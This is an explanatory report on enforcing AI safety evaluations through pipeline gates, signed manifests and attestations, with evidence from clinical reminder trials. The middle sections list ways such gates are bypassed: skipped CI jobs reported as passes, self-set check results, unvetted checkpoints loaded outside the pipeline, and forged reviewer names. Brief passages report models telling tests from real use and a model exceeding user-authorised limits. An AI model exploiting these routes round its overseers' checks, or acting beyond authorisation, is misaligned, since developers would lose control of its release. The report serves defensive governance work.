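# Automated prompts and gates for AI safety checks: whether software pipelines can ensure the checks are done

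## What are automated prompts and gates, and which AI safety checks could they enforce?

An engineer at an AI company starts deploying a newly trained model to staff, although nobody has run the cybersecurity evaluation that company policy requires first. Depending on how the company has set up its software, the engineer sees a reminder, finds the deployment blocked until someone runs the evaluation, or gets no message and carries on.

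A software pipeline is the sequence of automated steps that a change to code, data or a model goes through before it is used. A safety check is any required step meant to find or limit harm, such as an evaluation, a review or a configuration test. An automated prompt is a message that asks a person to do or reconsider something but does not stop them. A reminder is a prompt about a step not yet done. A gate is a pipeline step that blocks work until the work meets a stated condition.

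AI developers have promised many safety checks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks. Nine cover when evaluations take place, and nine give conditions for halting a deployment. But someone still has to remember to follow these policies. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, gives the usual case for automation, which is that when compliance checks sit outside the deployment process, models that fail them, or that nobody has properly verified, may still reach production.

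### Where checks fall due in the pipeline

Developers start work on a model by collecting text, images and other material, which they then clean and filter. They could be required to scan this data for illegal or dangerous content before any training begins. In *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) cite LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples that underlies the image generator Stable Diffusion and many models derived from it. The Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset.

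The next stage is the training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes a first phase that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a second phase that refines the result for particular uses. One check due before the run starts is a configuration test to see whether the training machines can reach the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out a policy to train frontier models without live internet access, and the company rebuilt its research systems for this purpose after a security incident in July 2026.

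During training, the developer saves copies of the model, known as checkpoints. A pipeline can compute a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact file) for each checkpoint and check that the hash is on record, so that later test results refer to one identifiable version. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposed a legal rule based on this record. Nobody could use a checkpoint inside the company, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days after the developer had filed its hash with an auditor. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

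The saved version is then evaluated. A typical check tests whether the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Internal deployment means use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff may connect the model to tools that write and run code on company systems, so it could cause harm well before any launch. In April 2026 Anthropic said it had added a 24-hour testing window before an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, became available in such tools. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large developers to publish how they review risk assessments when deciding to deploy a model or to use it extensively internally.

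At release, the check is usually a review of all the evidence together. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to outside customers. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends releasing a system in steps, first in a read-only mode and then in a limited rollout that the developer can quickly reverse.

Checks may need to be repeated long after release, because developers keep changing the instructions and filters around a model even when the model itself stays the same. Cesarano and Monperrus class the settings of such filters as safety-critical, since a deployed system can behave quite differently from the bare model that evaluators tested. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the system prompt, the standing text that the model receives before a user's first message, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled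 harmful requests on the company's website. Deleting those instructions could therefore make the product less safe without changing the model file or its hash. A sensible check is to rerun the harmful-request tests after every edit to the instructions. *SAGE* (2026), a proposed design for controlling high-impact AI systems, goes further by revoking approval after any material change and requiring a new evaluation and new signatures.

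### What a machine can check and what it has to take on trust

Some of these checks don't need a person. xAI's policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, allowed deployment if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions on an internal test. If there is a reliable way to score the answers, a program can run the test, calculate the share of questions the model answered and compare it with the limit.

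*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a working system of this sort, built for a marketing assistant that runs on language models. Every time a developer merged a change into the main code, the pipeline ran a set of test conversations on the new build and measured five things, including the share of safety tests passed, which had to reach 95%. A build that met all five targets went forward. The gate rejected any build that fell below 70% of any target, and engineers reviewed the cases in between. Over 38 runs, the gate rejected two builds. Both had stopped citing sources properly, and the gate would have let them through, even with its safety tests, if it had not also measured citations.

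Other checks need human judgement to carry out or to interpret. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its risk thresholds. A simple numerical gate would have recorded the threshold as reached. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models from one another and used simulated people as targets. That reading may well be right, but a company cannot make this kind of decision just by comparing two numbers. The final decision to deploy usually needs judgement too. OpenAI's policy, in the version METR quoted, assigns it to the company's leadership, which also decides whether to accept any remaining risk.

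For a third group of checks, the pipeline holds only a person's declaration that the check was done, such as a ticked box confirming that someone reviewed the origins of the training data or that a team read a risk report. The pipeline can require the tick, but it cannot distinguish a week's careful review from a minute's glance.

Attestations narrow this problem somewhat. An attestation is a signed record that a named check was run on one exact version of an artifact, with its result. In the *SAGE* design, independent security and safety approvers sign a release record containing the model's hash, the risk limits, the evaluator versions and an expiry date. The software then verifies the signatures, checks that the hash matches the model, and confirms that the record has not expired. A gate can thus establish who approved what and that the approval is still valid, but whether the approver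 thought hard about it remains a matter of trust. Cesarano and Monperrus identify a similar limit for claims about training. Two runs of the same training procedure produce different files, so outsiders can't verify a developer's claim about how a model was trained by repeating the run and comparing hashes, and the claim is only as trustworthy as whoever signed it.

### From a reminder to a hard gate

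Companies can enforce the same requirement with very different levels of strictness. The table shows six tools, from weakest to strongest, applied to the case of the engineer whose model lacks its cybersecurity evaluation.

| Tool | What happens | How the engineer can proceed without the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Passive reminder | A status page lists the evaluation as outstanding | Ignore the page |
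| Interrupting prompt | A message appears in the middle of the task | Close the message |
| Prompt requiring a reason | The message also asks why the evaluation is missing | Type any reason |
| Check that runs by default | The pipeline starts the evaluation as soon as someone saves a new model version | Cancel the evaluation |
| Overridable gate | The deployment stops | Record an override, usually with a reason |
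| Hard gate | The deployment stops | Impossible alone; someone else must approve an exception or change the rule |

An override is a decision to proceed against the instruction of a prompt or gate. A prompt that requires a reason can look much like an overridable gate on screen. By default, however, the deployment can continue after the prompt, whereas the gate keeps it stopped until the engineer expressly decides to override a failed rule.

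A check that runs by default doesn't block anyone, but it removes the need to remember to run it. For checks that a machine can run, this may be more useful than any message. It also works well with a gate, which can wait for the result.

Commercial software already offers much of this range. HashiCorp's Sentinel tests proposed changes against written rules, and a page of its manual, *Enforcement Levels*, lists three settings. An "advisory" rule is allowed to fail, with a warning shown to the user or logged. A "soft mandatory" rule must pass unless someone overrides it, and the override is recorded so that person can't later deny it. A "hard mandatory" rule must pass unless the rule itself is removed. The setting is separate from the text of the rule, so a company can introduce a rule as a warning and tighten it later, or loosen it just as easily, without rewriting it. The default is advisory,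 so a failed rule only produces a warning unless someone has chosen a stricter setting.

Stricter enforcement is not always better, because gates can stop something acceptable (a false block) or let something unacceptable through (a false pass). A mistaken reminder wastes a few seconds of an engineer's time, while a mistaken hard gate can hold up a team until somebody with authority is free to help. Some of the designs in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* therefore reserve human approval and stricter tests for higher-risk systems.

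### Four conditions for a check to prevent harm

A check prevents harm only if something triggers it, someone or something runs it, it can detect the problem, and someone acts on the result.

A trigger is the event or threshold that makes a check due, and it must be specific enough for software to detect. An Anthropic policy that METR quoted in 2025 called for a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or once six months of further improvements had accumulated. A pipeline can track the date and, with some work, a compute estimate. OpenAI's policy applied to any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous capability, which no program can detect on its own. A practical substitute is a cruder trigger that fires more often, such as every new checkpoint and every edit to a system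 prompt.

The check has to run in full and on the right version of the model. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that it is easy to test the wrong version, because developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to operate. The compressed copy keeps the old name but can give different answers, so a good result for the original may not hold for the copy that customers use.

Detection is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. It adds that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-question tests can miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

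The 24-hour window for Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a safety check can depend on what its tests detect. Anthropic triggered the check and ran about a dozen lines of testing. Research leaders reviewed the findings before lifting the block. The testers found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most concerning behaviours appeared only later, when staff were using the model under monitoring.

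Acting on a test result can be expensive, especially close to a launch. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference, after tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what users had authorised.

Prompts and gates mainly help get checks triggered and run. A gate can also enforce action on the results by keeping a model that failed its evaluation from moving forward. Neither makes a weak evaluation better at finding problems.

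Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dangerous flaw is present and the required check is triggered 95% of the time. When triggered, the check is run 95% of the time; when run, it detects the flaw 60% of the time; and when it detects the flaw, the company acts 90% of the time. The chance that the check prevents the harm is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 49%. Perfect triggering and running would raise this to 54%. A gate that also guaranteed action would raise it to 60%, the maximum possible with a 60% detection rate. Improving detection to 90%, with the other original rates unchanged, would give 73%.

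Prompts and gates could help more if people often forget the check. If triggering and running each succeed 60% of the time, the same evaluation would prevent the harm only 19% of the time, and perfecting those two steps would nearly triple that, again to 54%. How much a company could gain from prompts and gates therefore depends heavily on how often it misses checks now.

The example also assumes that detection stays the same while the other numbers change, but a gate can change detection too. When Anthropic reviewed its 24-hour window, it found that the gate's time limit had encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures. The gate also restricted access to a small group, which reduced the variety of situations in which the model was tried.

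## How does a gate work inside a software pipeline?

Software teams developed gates to control changes to code, and AI developers can also use them for models and their settings. Suppose an engineer wants to shorten the system prompt of a company's chatbot. The prompt is a text file stored with the product's code, and the company requires the chatbot to pass tests of how it handles harmful requests after every edit to the prompt.

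### From a proposed change to a merge

GitHub, a service where many companies store their code, lets a company keep the official copy of the file on a "protected branch". The engineer edits a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the edit into the official copy. Every saved version, or commit, has its own hash.

Opening the pull request starts the tests. A separate machine fetches the commit, runs the tests and sends the result to GitHub, which records it against the commit's hash. GitHub then compares the results with the checks an administrator has required for the branch. If a required check has failed or has no result, GitHub blocks the merge. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can also require a certain number of approving reviews, or a review by the file's designated owner.

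If the tests fail, the engineer rewrites the prompt and saves it again. This creates a new commit with a new hash, and under GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, a pass on an earlier commit doesn't count. By default, the engineer must also bring in everyone else's recent changes before merging, because two edits that are harmless alone can be harmful together. For example, one engineer might remove a safety instruction because a filter covers the same problem, while another removes the filter because the instruction covers it.

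### Policy as code

A company can write its rules for required checks as short programs, a practice known as policy as code. A program can express conditions that a plain list of checks can't, such as "a model that can run code needs a cybersecurity result from the past 30 days and two approvals". Open Policy Agent, an open-source program for this purpose, receives facts about a proposed deployment, evaluates them against the rules and returns a decision. Because it is separate from the deployment systems, a safety team can keep one set of rules for many of them. But Open Policy Agent can't block a deployment itself, so the gate works only if the deployment system enforces the decision.

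A simple rule in the program's language, Rego, might read:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.cyber_test.result == "pass"
    input.cyber_test.model_hash == input.model_hash
}
```

The first line denies every deployment by default. The block below it allows a deployment if the cybersecurity test passed and the test result has the same hash as the model in the request. If no test result exists, neither condition is met, so the default applies.

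A small difference in how someone writes the rule can reverse that outcome. The main example in Open Policy Agent's documentation, about network security, allows a change if it finds no violations. If a request left out the list of servers, the program would find no violations and allow it. A similar safety rule, such as "refuse if the model failed its evaluation", would let through a model that was never evaluated. It is safer to require evidence that the model passed.

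### A model candidate and its manifest

Suppose the company wants to give its staff a new model. A signed file called a manifest holds the evidence for that release. The table shows an invented example.

| Field | Example | What the software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash 7c1e… | The file in the deployment request has this hash |
| System prompt, tools and settings | Hash 40ab… | The settings in the request have this hash |
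| Required checks | Cybersecurity, biology, harmful requests | Every check on the list has a result |
| Results | Pass, pass, pass | Each result has a valid signature and refers to 7c1e… |
| Evaluator version | Test suite 3.2 | The company still accepts this version |
| Approvers | A safety lead and a security lead | Both signatures are valid, and neither person built the model |
| Expiry date | 30 days after signing | The date has not passed |

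The results take the form of attestations, and an open framework called in-toto provides a common format for them. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches an attestation to its subject purely by hash, and the subject's name is optional. The results therefore still apply if a model is renamed, but not if the model itself is altered. The in-toto format for test results has fields for the overall result, the test configuration and the individual tests that passed, failed or produced warnings.

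When the engineer requests the deployment, the deployment system computes the hash of the model file and finds the matching manifest. It verifies the signatures to confirm who issued the manifest and each result, and that nobody has altered them since. It then sends their contents and the current date to the policy program. If the decision is yes, the model goes live. Otherwise the deployment stops, and the engineer sees which condition failed.

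The system can also save a record of the decision. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering, has a format for such records that includes the time, the hash of the policy and the outcome. An investigator could later use the hash to establish which version of the policy the company applied.

Someone other than the engineer has to set the list of required checks, or the engineer could pass the gate by leaving a check off. The in-toto framework keeps the expected steps in a separate file called a layout. Verification fails if the record of an expected step is missing, according to DevGuard's *The In-Toto Framework*.

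This signing and verifying takes little time. According to OWASP's conference slides *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, it adds 30 to 90 seconds to the pipeline, or about 15 seconds after tuning, which is negligible for a model whose evaluations take days. The slides also list new kinds of error, including missing attestations and failed signature checks, and these could block an acceptable model.

### When the evidence no longer fits the model

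If an engineer compresses the model after testing, the new file has a new hash. No result or approval refers to that hash, so the deployment system refuses the file until someone tests it. SLSA's *Source* similarly requires reviewers to approve the final version of code, including any changes made during the review. On GitHub, an approval can remain valid after later edits unless an administrator turns on this protection.

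The hash in *SAGE* covers the model, the system prompt, the tools and the routing of requests, because a hash of the model file alone would miss a change to the prompt. But this means that even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt invalidates the results. A company could exempt trivial edits, but someone would have to decide which edits are trivial, and a wrong decision could let an untested change through.

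Evidence can also become outdated while the model stays the same, because evaluators may have found better ways to draw out dangerous abilities since the original test. An expiry date forces the company to reassess the model. A gate that operates only at deployment wouldn't do this, because a model already in use doesn't go through deployment again. *SAGE* addresses this by allowing a model to stay live only while its manifest is valid, and monitoring software checks for expired manifests.

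The same arrangement lets a company revoke approval early. If engineers found a serious fault in test suite 3.2, they could remove it from the list of accepted versions. Every manifest that relied on it would then become invalid, and the company would have to withdraw the affected models until they had been retested.

An engineer might try to approve a model they built, so the software can compare the builder's identity with the approver's and refuse the approval if they match. SLSA's highest level for source code requires at least two trusted people to agree to every change. Less obviously, a reviewer could add code to a colleague's pull request and then approve the whole request. GitHub has an optional setting that prevents this by requiring approval from someone other than the last person to change the code.

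Under SLSA, only humans count as trusted people, so an engineer can't use an AI coding agent as the second reviewer. However, a company may permanently exempt an automated tool from the review rule.

Comparing identities works only if nobody can sign as somebody else. CorvidLabs' *Policy reference*, the manual for a small tool that checks attestations, notes that a rule about reviewers' names does not stop someone from using another reviewer's name. The company has to tie each name to a cryptographic key. Even then, two valid signatures may not represent two independent opinions, especially if both people report to the manager who wants the model released.

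### Failing open and failing closed

If the evaluation service is down, the deployment system has no result to check. A gate fails closed if it blocks the work in this situation, and fails open if it lets the work through.

When a required check doesn't run, GitHub may block the merge or allow it, depending on why the check didn't run. If a whole set of tests never starts, its checks stay "pending" and block the merge. But if a condition in the settings causes the pipeline to skip a single job, GitHub records that job as a success. The pipeline also skips a job when an earlier job it depends on has failed, and the skipped job may not block the merge.

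This could easily affect a safety check. Suppose the pipeline starts a test server in one job and runs the harmful-request tests on it in the next, and only the second job is a required check. If the server fails to start, the pipeline skips the tests and GitHub may allow the merge. Engineers can prevent this with a setting that makes the second job run even if the first fails, but only if they know about the problem. CircleCI, a company that runs automated tests for code on GitHub, had also planned to report skipped jobs as successes. According to its *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration*, it decided instead not to report them at all, so that required checks would have to run.

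Evaluation services can fail on a large scale. In an experiment for *SAGE*, ten AI models answered test prompts and other AI models judged the answers. Only 449 of 1,588 attempted judgements succeeded, and two of the ten models had no judged answers about chemical and biological risks. A gate that failed open would have passed both models without any evidence in that area, while one that failed closed would have blocked them because of a fault in the judging system.

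Failing closed is usually the better choice for a new model, since the company can keep using the old one while it repairs the evaluation service. It is riskier when a live model is causing harm, because the gate could delay an urgent fix. *SAGE* partly avoids this by letting its control software restrict the live model or restore a previously approved version, but not approve anything new. Emergencies that these steps can't resolve would need an override procedure.

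A middle course is to refer the decision to a person whenever the automated decision ends in an error, as *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes. This avoids a standstill, but if the engineer waiting to deploy can give the approval, that engineer can override a hard gate every time the service goes down.

### Where enforcement has to sit

Checks on an engineer's own computer are useful as an early warning, but the engineer can skip them. The gate therefore has to run on a system that the engineer can't alter, such as the server that holds the official code or the one that deploys models. That system also has to examine the evidence that the checks were done. SLSA's *Verifying artifacts* says that provenance, the record of how a piece of software was made, "doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it".

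Gates on a server can also have loopholes. By default, GitHub's branch rules don't apply to administrators. Anyone with permission to change the code can also set the result of any check, unless an administrator has specified which application must report it. Without that setting, the engineer who shortened the system prompt could mark the harmful-request tests as passed without running them.

SLSA defines three levels of protection against forged records for build systems, which turn source code into finished software. At level 1, a record exists but is trivial to forge. At level 2, a hosted platform creates and signs the record. Level 3 also keeps the signing key away from any step that the platform's users can define. The equivalent for AI evaluations would be to deny the team whose model is being tested access to the key that signs the results.

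A gate has no effect on work that never goes through the pipeline. SLSA cites the attack on Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools. The attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the storage from which customers downloaded the product. At an AI company, a researcher might also bypass the gate by loading a saved checkpoint onto spare chips and sharing it with colleagues without making a deployment request.

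The company could try to restrict access so that the official pipeline is the only route. SLSA considers such configurations "almost impossible to get right and keep right", because administrators make mistakes, grant too many permissions and add people to access lists. It recommends keeping the restrictions and also requiring an attestation for each artifact. An AI company could apply this by configuring every computing cluster to run only models with a valid manifest, however the files got there. Any cluster without that check would remain a way around the pipeline. Theft would also remain one, since a thief can run the model on other machines, and *SAGE* explicitly leaves stolen models out of its scope.

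Someone may also switch a gate off for a while. SLSA requires organisations to track each control from a definite starting version. If anyone adds a change while the control is off, the organisation can no longer claim unbroken protection and must restart tracking from a new version.

### Gating a human judgement

Programs cannot test some conditions directly. *The role of attestations in a secure software supply chain*, a blog post by the security firm Chainguard, gives the example of checking that a company's own developers wrote a piece of code. The gate can instead require a signed statement from someone the company trusts to confirm this.

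For the model in the table, the statement might be "I have read the risk report with hash 93d0…, and I accept the remaining risk of giving model 7c1e… to staff." Software can check that the signer has the authority to make this decision, that the statement refers to the right report and model, and that it is recent enough. The company still has to trust the signer's judgement, but a specific statement is better than a ticked box because it records which report the signer claimed to have read. An investigator could then find out whether that report left out a serious test failure.

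A company can also add conditions that make a careful review easier. SLSA requires the system to show reviewers clearly what a proposed change would do. GitHub can block a merge until someone has marked every comment as resolved, although a person can mark a comment as resolved without fixing the problem.

A gate needs to protect objections as well as approvals. If a GitHub reviewer requests changes and then becomes unavailable, anyone with permission to change the code can dismiss the objection, unless an administrator has restricted that power. This may be reasonable for a minor code change, but it would be a poor way to handle a safety reviewer's objection to a model. Under *SAGE*, by contrast, a model can't go live while any blocking finding is unresolved.

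### SAGE as a full specification

*SAGE*, which appeared in July 2026, combines most of these mechanisms in one release rule. At time *t*, a model is eligible only if:

valid signature AND *t* < expiry AND no blocking findings AND *A* AND *M* AND *R* AND *S* AND *X* AND *q*<sub>d</sub> ≤ *β*<sub>d</sub> for every risk area *d*

*A*, *M*, *R*, *S* and *X* are yes-or-no entries that record whether access limits, monitoring, rollback, security and approval are in place. The term *q*<sub>d</sub> is the estimated risk in area *d*, and *β*<sub>d</sub> is the limit for that area. The six areas include cyberattacks, fraud, and chemical and biological harm.

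Every condition must hold, so an excellent result in one area can't make up for a bad one elsewhere. The paper proves that tightening a limit, adding a blocking finding or letting the manifest expire can never turn a refusal into an approval, because each of these changes can only make a condition false or leave it as it was. The proof takes the entries in the manifest as given, so the rule can still approve a dangerous model if a weak evaluation underestimates its risk.

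Requiring more evaluations may help less if they can all fail for the same reason. *SAGE* gives a formula for the chance that several detectors all miss the same danger, and the reasoning also applies to the tests in a gate. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous flaw 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if there is also a 5% chance of a shared failure, for instance because the model recognises all three as tests, the chance that every test misses the flaw could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%. Adding more tests with the same weakness can't bring that figure below 5%.

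The paper reports a computer check of a simplified version of the gate's design, with eight possible states. The check confirmed that a model can't go live without meeting every requirement and that an expired manifest takes the model out of use. But the signing, review and rollback services exist only as specifications, which don't show that the gate works in practice. The experiment with ten models compared their answers to prompts and didn't test the gate. The paper therefore provides no data on how many missed evaluations the gate would prevent, how many acceptable models it would block, or whether staff would find ways around it.

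*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes gates at every stage of AI development, including limits on carbon emissions and water use, but it also leaves testing their effectiveness to later work. In its discussion of the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul, *SAGE* notes that "publishing a framework is not evidence that it has been implemented".

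## Do reminders and checklists change what clinicians do?

Doctors sometimes leave out tests, vaccinations and treatments that they know a patient should have. Clinics have used computer reminders to reduce these omissions since the 1970s, and researchers have tested the reminders in more than 100 controlled trials. Proposals such as *SAGE* have no such data, so the medical trials are a good source of evidence on how often software reminders get people to do a required step.

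On average, reminders raise the share of patients who receive the recommended care by only about 4 to 6 percentage points, although a minority of systems do far better.

### The typical gain

McDonald (1976) reported the first trial in *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man*. A computer applied 390 rules to patients' records and printed any relevant reminders on the form that the doctor used during the visit. For a patient taking a diuretic, for example, the reminder might be to check the patient's blood potassium. One group of trainee doctors received the reminders for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups swapped.

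Tang writes in *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, a later commentary on the trial, that doctors at every level of training took the suggested actions about twice as often when they had the reminders. McDonald concluded that the doctors had been overlooking things they meant to do, and Tang thinks this is why they accepted the reminders so readily. A follow-up trial, reported in *Physician response to computer reminders* (McDonald, Wilson and McCabe, 1980), supports this view. The researchers added references to medical research to some of the reminders. The references made no significant difference to how often doctors responded, and the doctors didn't read the articles, even though copies were kept close at hand.

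Later trials mostly found smaller effects. Cochrane's *On screen point of care computer reminders to improve care and health*, a 2009 review by Shojania and colleagues, covered 28 studies of reminders shown on screen while a doctor makes decisions about a patient. The median gain was 4.2 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.8 to 18.8 points.

Some of the same researchers later reviewed much more evidence. *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) analysed 122 trials with 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Each trial compared clinicians who had on-screen prompts with others giving usual care over the same period. The prompts raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by an average of 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6).

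In the typical comparison group, 39.4% of patients received the recommended care. A typical system would raise this to about 45%, so more than half of patients would still not receive it. Even counting only the best result from each trial, the average gain is 8.5 points, which would also leave more than half without the recommended care.

Patients' health improved even less. Thirty of the trials reported clinical results such as whether patients reached a target blood pressure or avoided serious bleeding. The median gain was 0.3 points, and in at least a quarter of cases the results were slightly worse with the prompts. In an editorial on the review, Sarkar and Samal called these systems' performance "disappointing".

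Arithmetic may be part of the explanation. If six more patients in every 100 receive a treatment, and it helps one in ten of those who receive it, only 0.6 more patients in every 100 benefit. Some recommended steps are also only weakly connected to health. Kwan and colleagues advise hospitals to consider how strong this connection is before adding a prompt, because getting clinicians to do a step of doubtful value slightly more often may not justify another interruption.

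Reports of individual trials can make the gains look larger than they are. Coma, Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of electronic point-of-care reminders versus monthly feedback*, studied 269 primary care centres in Catalonia. Staff at every centre could see a monthly report on how well they followed clinical recommendations. At about half the centres, staff also saw a pop-up when they opened the record of a patient with outstanding items. Staff dealt with 27.5% of the outstanding items at the centres with pop-ups and 22.8% at the others. The researchers describe this as a 20.6% improvement and compare it favourably with Cochrane's 4.2. But the 20.6% is a relative increase, while Cochrane's figure is in percentage points. By that measure, the Catalan gain was 4.7, which is about average.

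### Which prompts work better

A quarter of the trials in Kwan and colleagues' review reported gains of 10 to 62 points. If researchers could identify what the systems in those trials had in common, others could copy it.

Two features looked promising. Compared with other systems, gains were 4.8 points larger in those that required clinicians to acknowledge the prompt and give a reason for not following it, and 4.4 points larger in those that let clinicians carry out the recommended action, such as ordering a test, from within the prompt. Both features would be easy to copy in a software pipeline. For example, a message about a missing evaluation could include a button that starts it.

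However, these comparisons are weak evidence that the features caused the larger gains. Researchers assigned clinicians at random, or nearly so, to work with or without a prompt, but they didn't choose the prompts' features at random. Perhaps hospitals ask for a reason mainly when a recommendation is important, and clinicians would have followed those recommendations more often anyway. Gains also varied with characteristics of the trials themselves, and were 14.7 points larger in trials with children than in other trials and 3.7 points larger in small trials than in big ones.

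The result for requiring a reason was also barely distinguishable from no effect, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 9.6 points. When Kwan and colleagues considered several characteristics together, neither feature remained in their final model. Only treating children and having a low starting rate of recommended care remained, and the low starting rate went with an extra gain of 3.2 points. These two characteristics left the variation between trials essentially unexplained. The researchers conclude that achieving a worthwhile improvement is "largely a case of trial and error".

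The link with low starting rates is plausible, since a reminder can't help people who already do the step. It also fits the calculation in the first section, where prompts were most useful to a company that often missed its checks.

A better way to test a feature is to assign different versions of the same prompt at random, as Coma and colleagues did. Staff who saw only the pop-up dealt with 26.8% of outstanding items. The figure was 27.8% with a coloured icon added to the day's list of appointments, and 28.0% when staff could choose which reminders to see. These differences were not statistically significant.

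The subject of the reminder seems to have mattered more. Reminders to screen people with diabetes for eye disease raised the rate from 20.1% to 27.5%, but reminders to encourage patients to stop smoking raised it only from 11.4% to 12.7%.

### Unused systems and ignored alerts

One likely reason for the small gains is that clinicians often don't use the systems. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, reviewed 55 studies of systems that clinicians were free to ignore. On average, clinicians used the systems 34.2% of the times they could have, with a wide confidence interval of 23.2% to 47.1%. In the studies that counted people instead of occasions, about a third of clinicians never used the system.

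True uptake may be even lower, because researchers are probably more willing to publish a high figure than a low one. Only 55 of the 443 studies that otherwise qualified for the review reported uptake. When a prompt failed in one of the other studies, readers can't tell whether clinicians never looked at it or read it and disagreed.

Kouri and colleagues found higher uptake when someone had formally checked the availability and quality of the patient data behind the advice, and also when the project had dealt with other obstacles to the recommended action, such as the cost of a medicine. Requiring a reason for ignoring the advice had no clear link with uptake. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, but the point about obstacles makes sense. A reminder to run an AI evaluation would also achieve little if the team had no computing time to run it.

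*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) found that 58 of 69 studies reported better prescribing with alerts, but this count doesn't show how large the improvements were. The weaker, non-randomised studies reported a benefit more often (50 of 56) than the randomised trials did (8 of 13). Most of the non-randomised studies compared prescribing before and after the alerts began, and only 12 allowed for seasonal changes. The randomised trials are probably the better guide, although they had weaknesses too, and one ended early because an alert that was close to a hard stop had delayed urgent treatment for four patients.

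Clinicians often override drug safety alerts. Bell and colleagues cite an older review by van der Sijs and colleagues that found override rates between 49% and 96%. They also cite evidence that many alerts are not relevant to the patient. Repeated irrelevant warnings can cause alert fatigue, the tendency to dismiss warnings unread.

A high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians are careless. Suppose 90 of every 100 alerts are irrelevant. A doctor who reads them all and overrides exactly those 90 has made no mistakes. A doctor who stops reading and overrides 90 at random has the same 90% override rate, but will miss about nine of the ten alerts that matter. To tell the two apart, a hospital would have to review a sample of the overrides and judge whether each was justified.

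Trials provide little evidence on how to prevent alert fatigue. Only 17 of the 122 trials in Kwan and colleagues' analysis tested systems designed or delivered with alert fatigue in mind. Gains from those systems were 1.7 points larger than gains from the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Besides alert fatigue, clinicians may ignore a prompt because another concern matters more to them. Kwan and colleagues give the example of a pop-up about the approved uses of a powerful antibiotic. A doctor whose patient is very ill may be far more worried about the patient getting worse than about the harm to public health from overusing antibiotics. This doctor hasn't forgotten anything, so a reminder is unlikely to change the decision.

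Researchers also don't know whether reminders lose their effect over time. *Overview of systematic reviews of the effectiveness of reminders* (Cheung, Weir and colleagues, 2012) examined 35 reviews and found that most of the underlying studies were too short to settle the question.

### Reminders to check laboratory equipment

Most medical reminders are about a particular patient's care. A trial in Denmark's Capital Region is closer to an AI safety check, because it reminded doctors' practices to check the accuracy of their own equipment. In *The effectiveness of computer reminders for improving quality assessment for point-of-care testing*, Kousgaard, Siersma and colleagues (2013) studied practices that measured haemoglobin or glucose in patients' blood on site.

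Guidelines recommended a monthly "split test" for each type of measurement. The practice measured a patient's blood on its own device and sent a sample from the same patient to a central laboratory, which compared the two results. If the results differed too much, the laboratory expected another split test, and if the problem continued, it helped the practice find the cause. In the four months before the trial, about half of practices did no split tests, and none did as many as three-quarters of the recommended number.

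The researchers randomly divided 286 practices into two groups. They included every eligible practice whether or not it wanted to take part, so the results don't depend on enthusiastic volunteers. If a practice had missed its split tests, its patient record system showed a message that staff had to open and approve. One group received these reminders for four months, then the other group did, and then the reminders stopped. The table shows the average number of split tests per practice in each period, out of a maximum of eight.

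| Four-month period | Group reminded first | Group reminded second |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| First period | 3.76 (with reminders) | 2.35 |
| Second period | 3.41 | 3.81 (with reminders) |
| Third period | 3.18 | 2.83 |

In the first period, 84% of the practices with reminders did at least one split test, compared with 60% of those without. This 24-point difference is far larger than the average gain in the reviews. The practices with reminders were also more likely to do at least three-quarters of their tests (26% compared with 13%).

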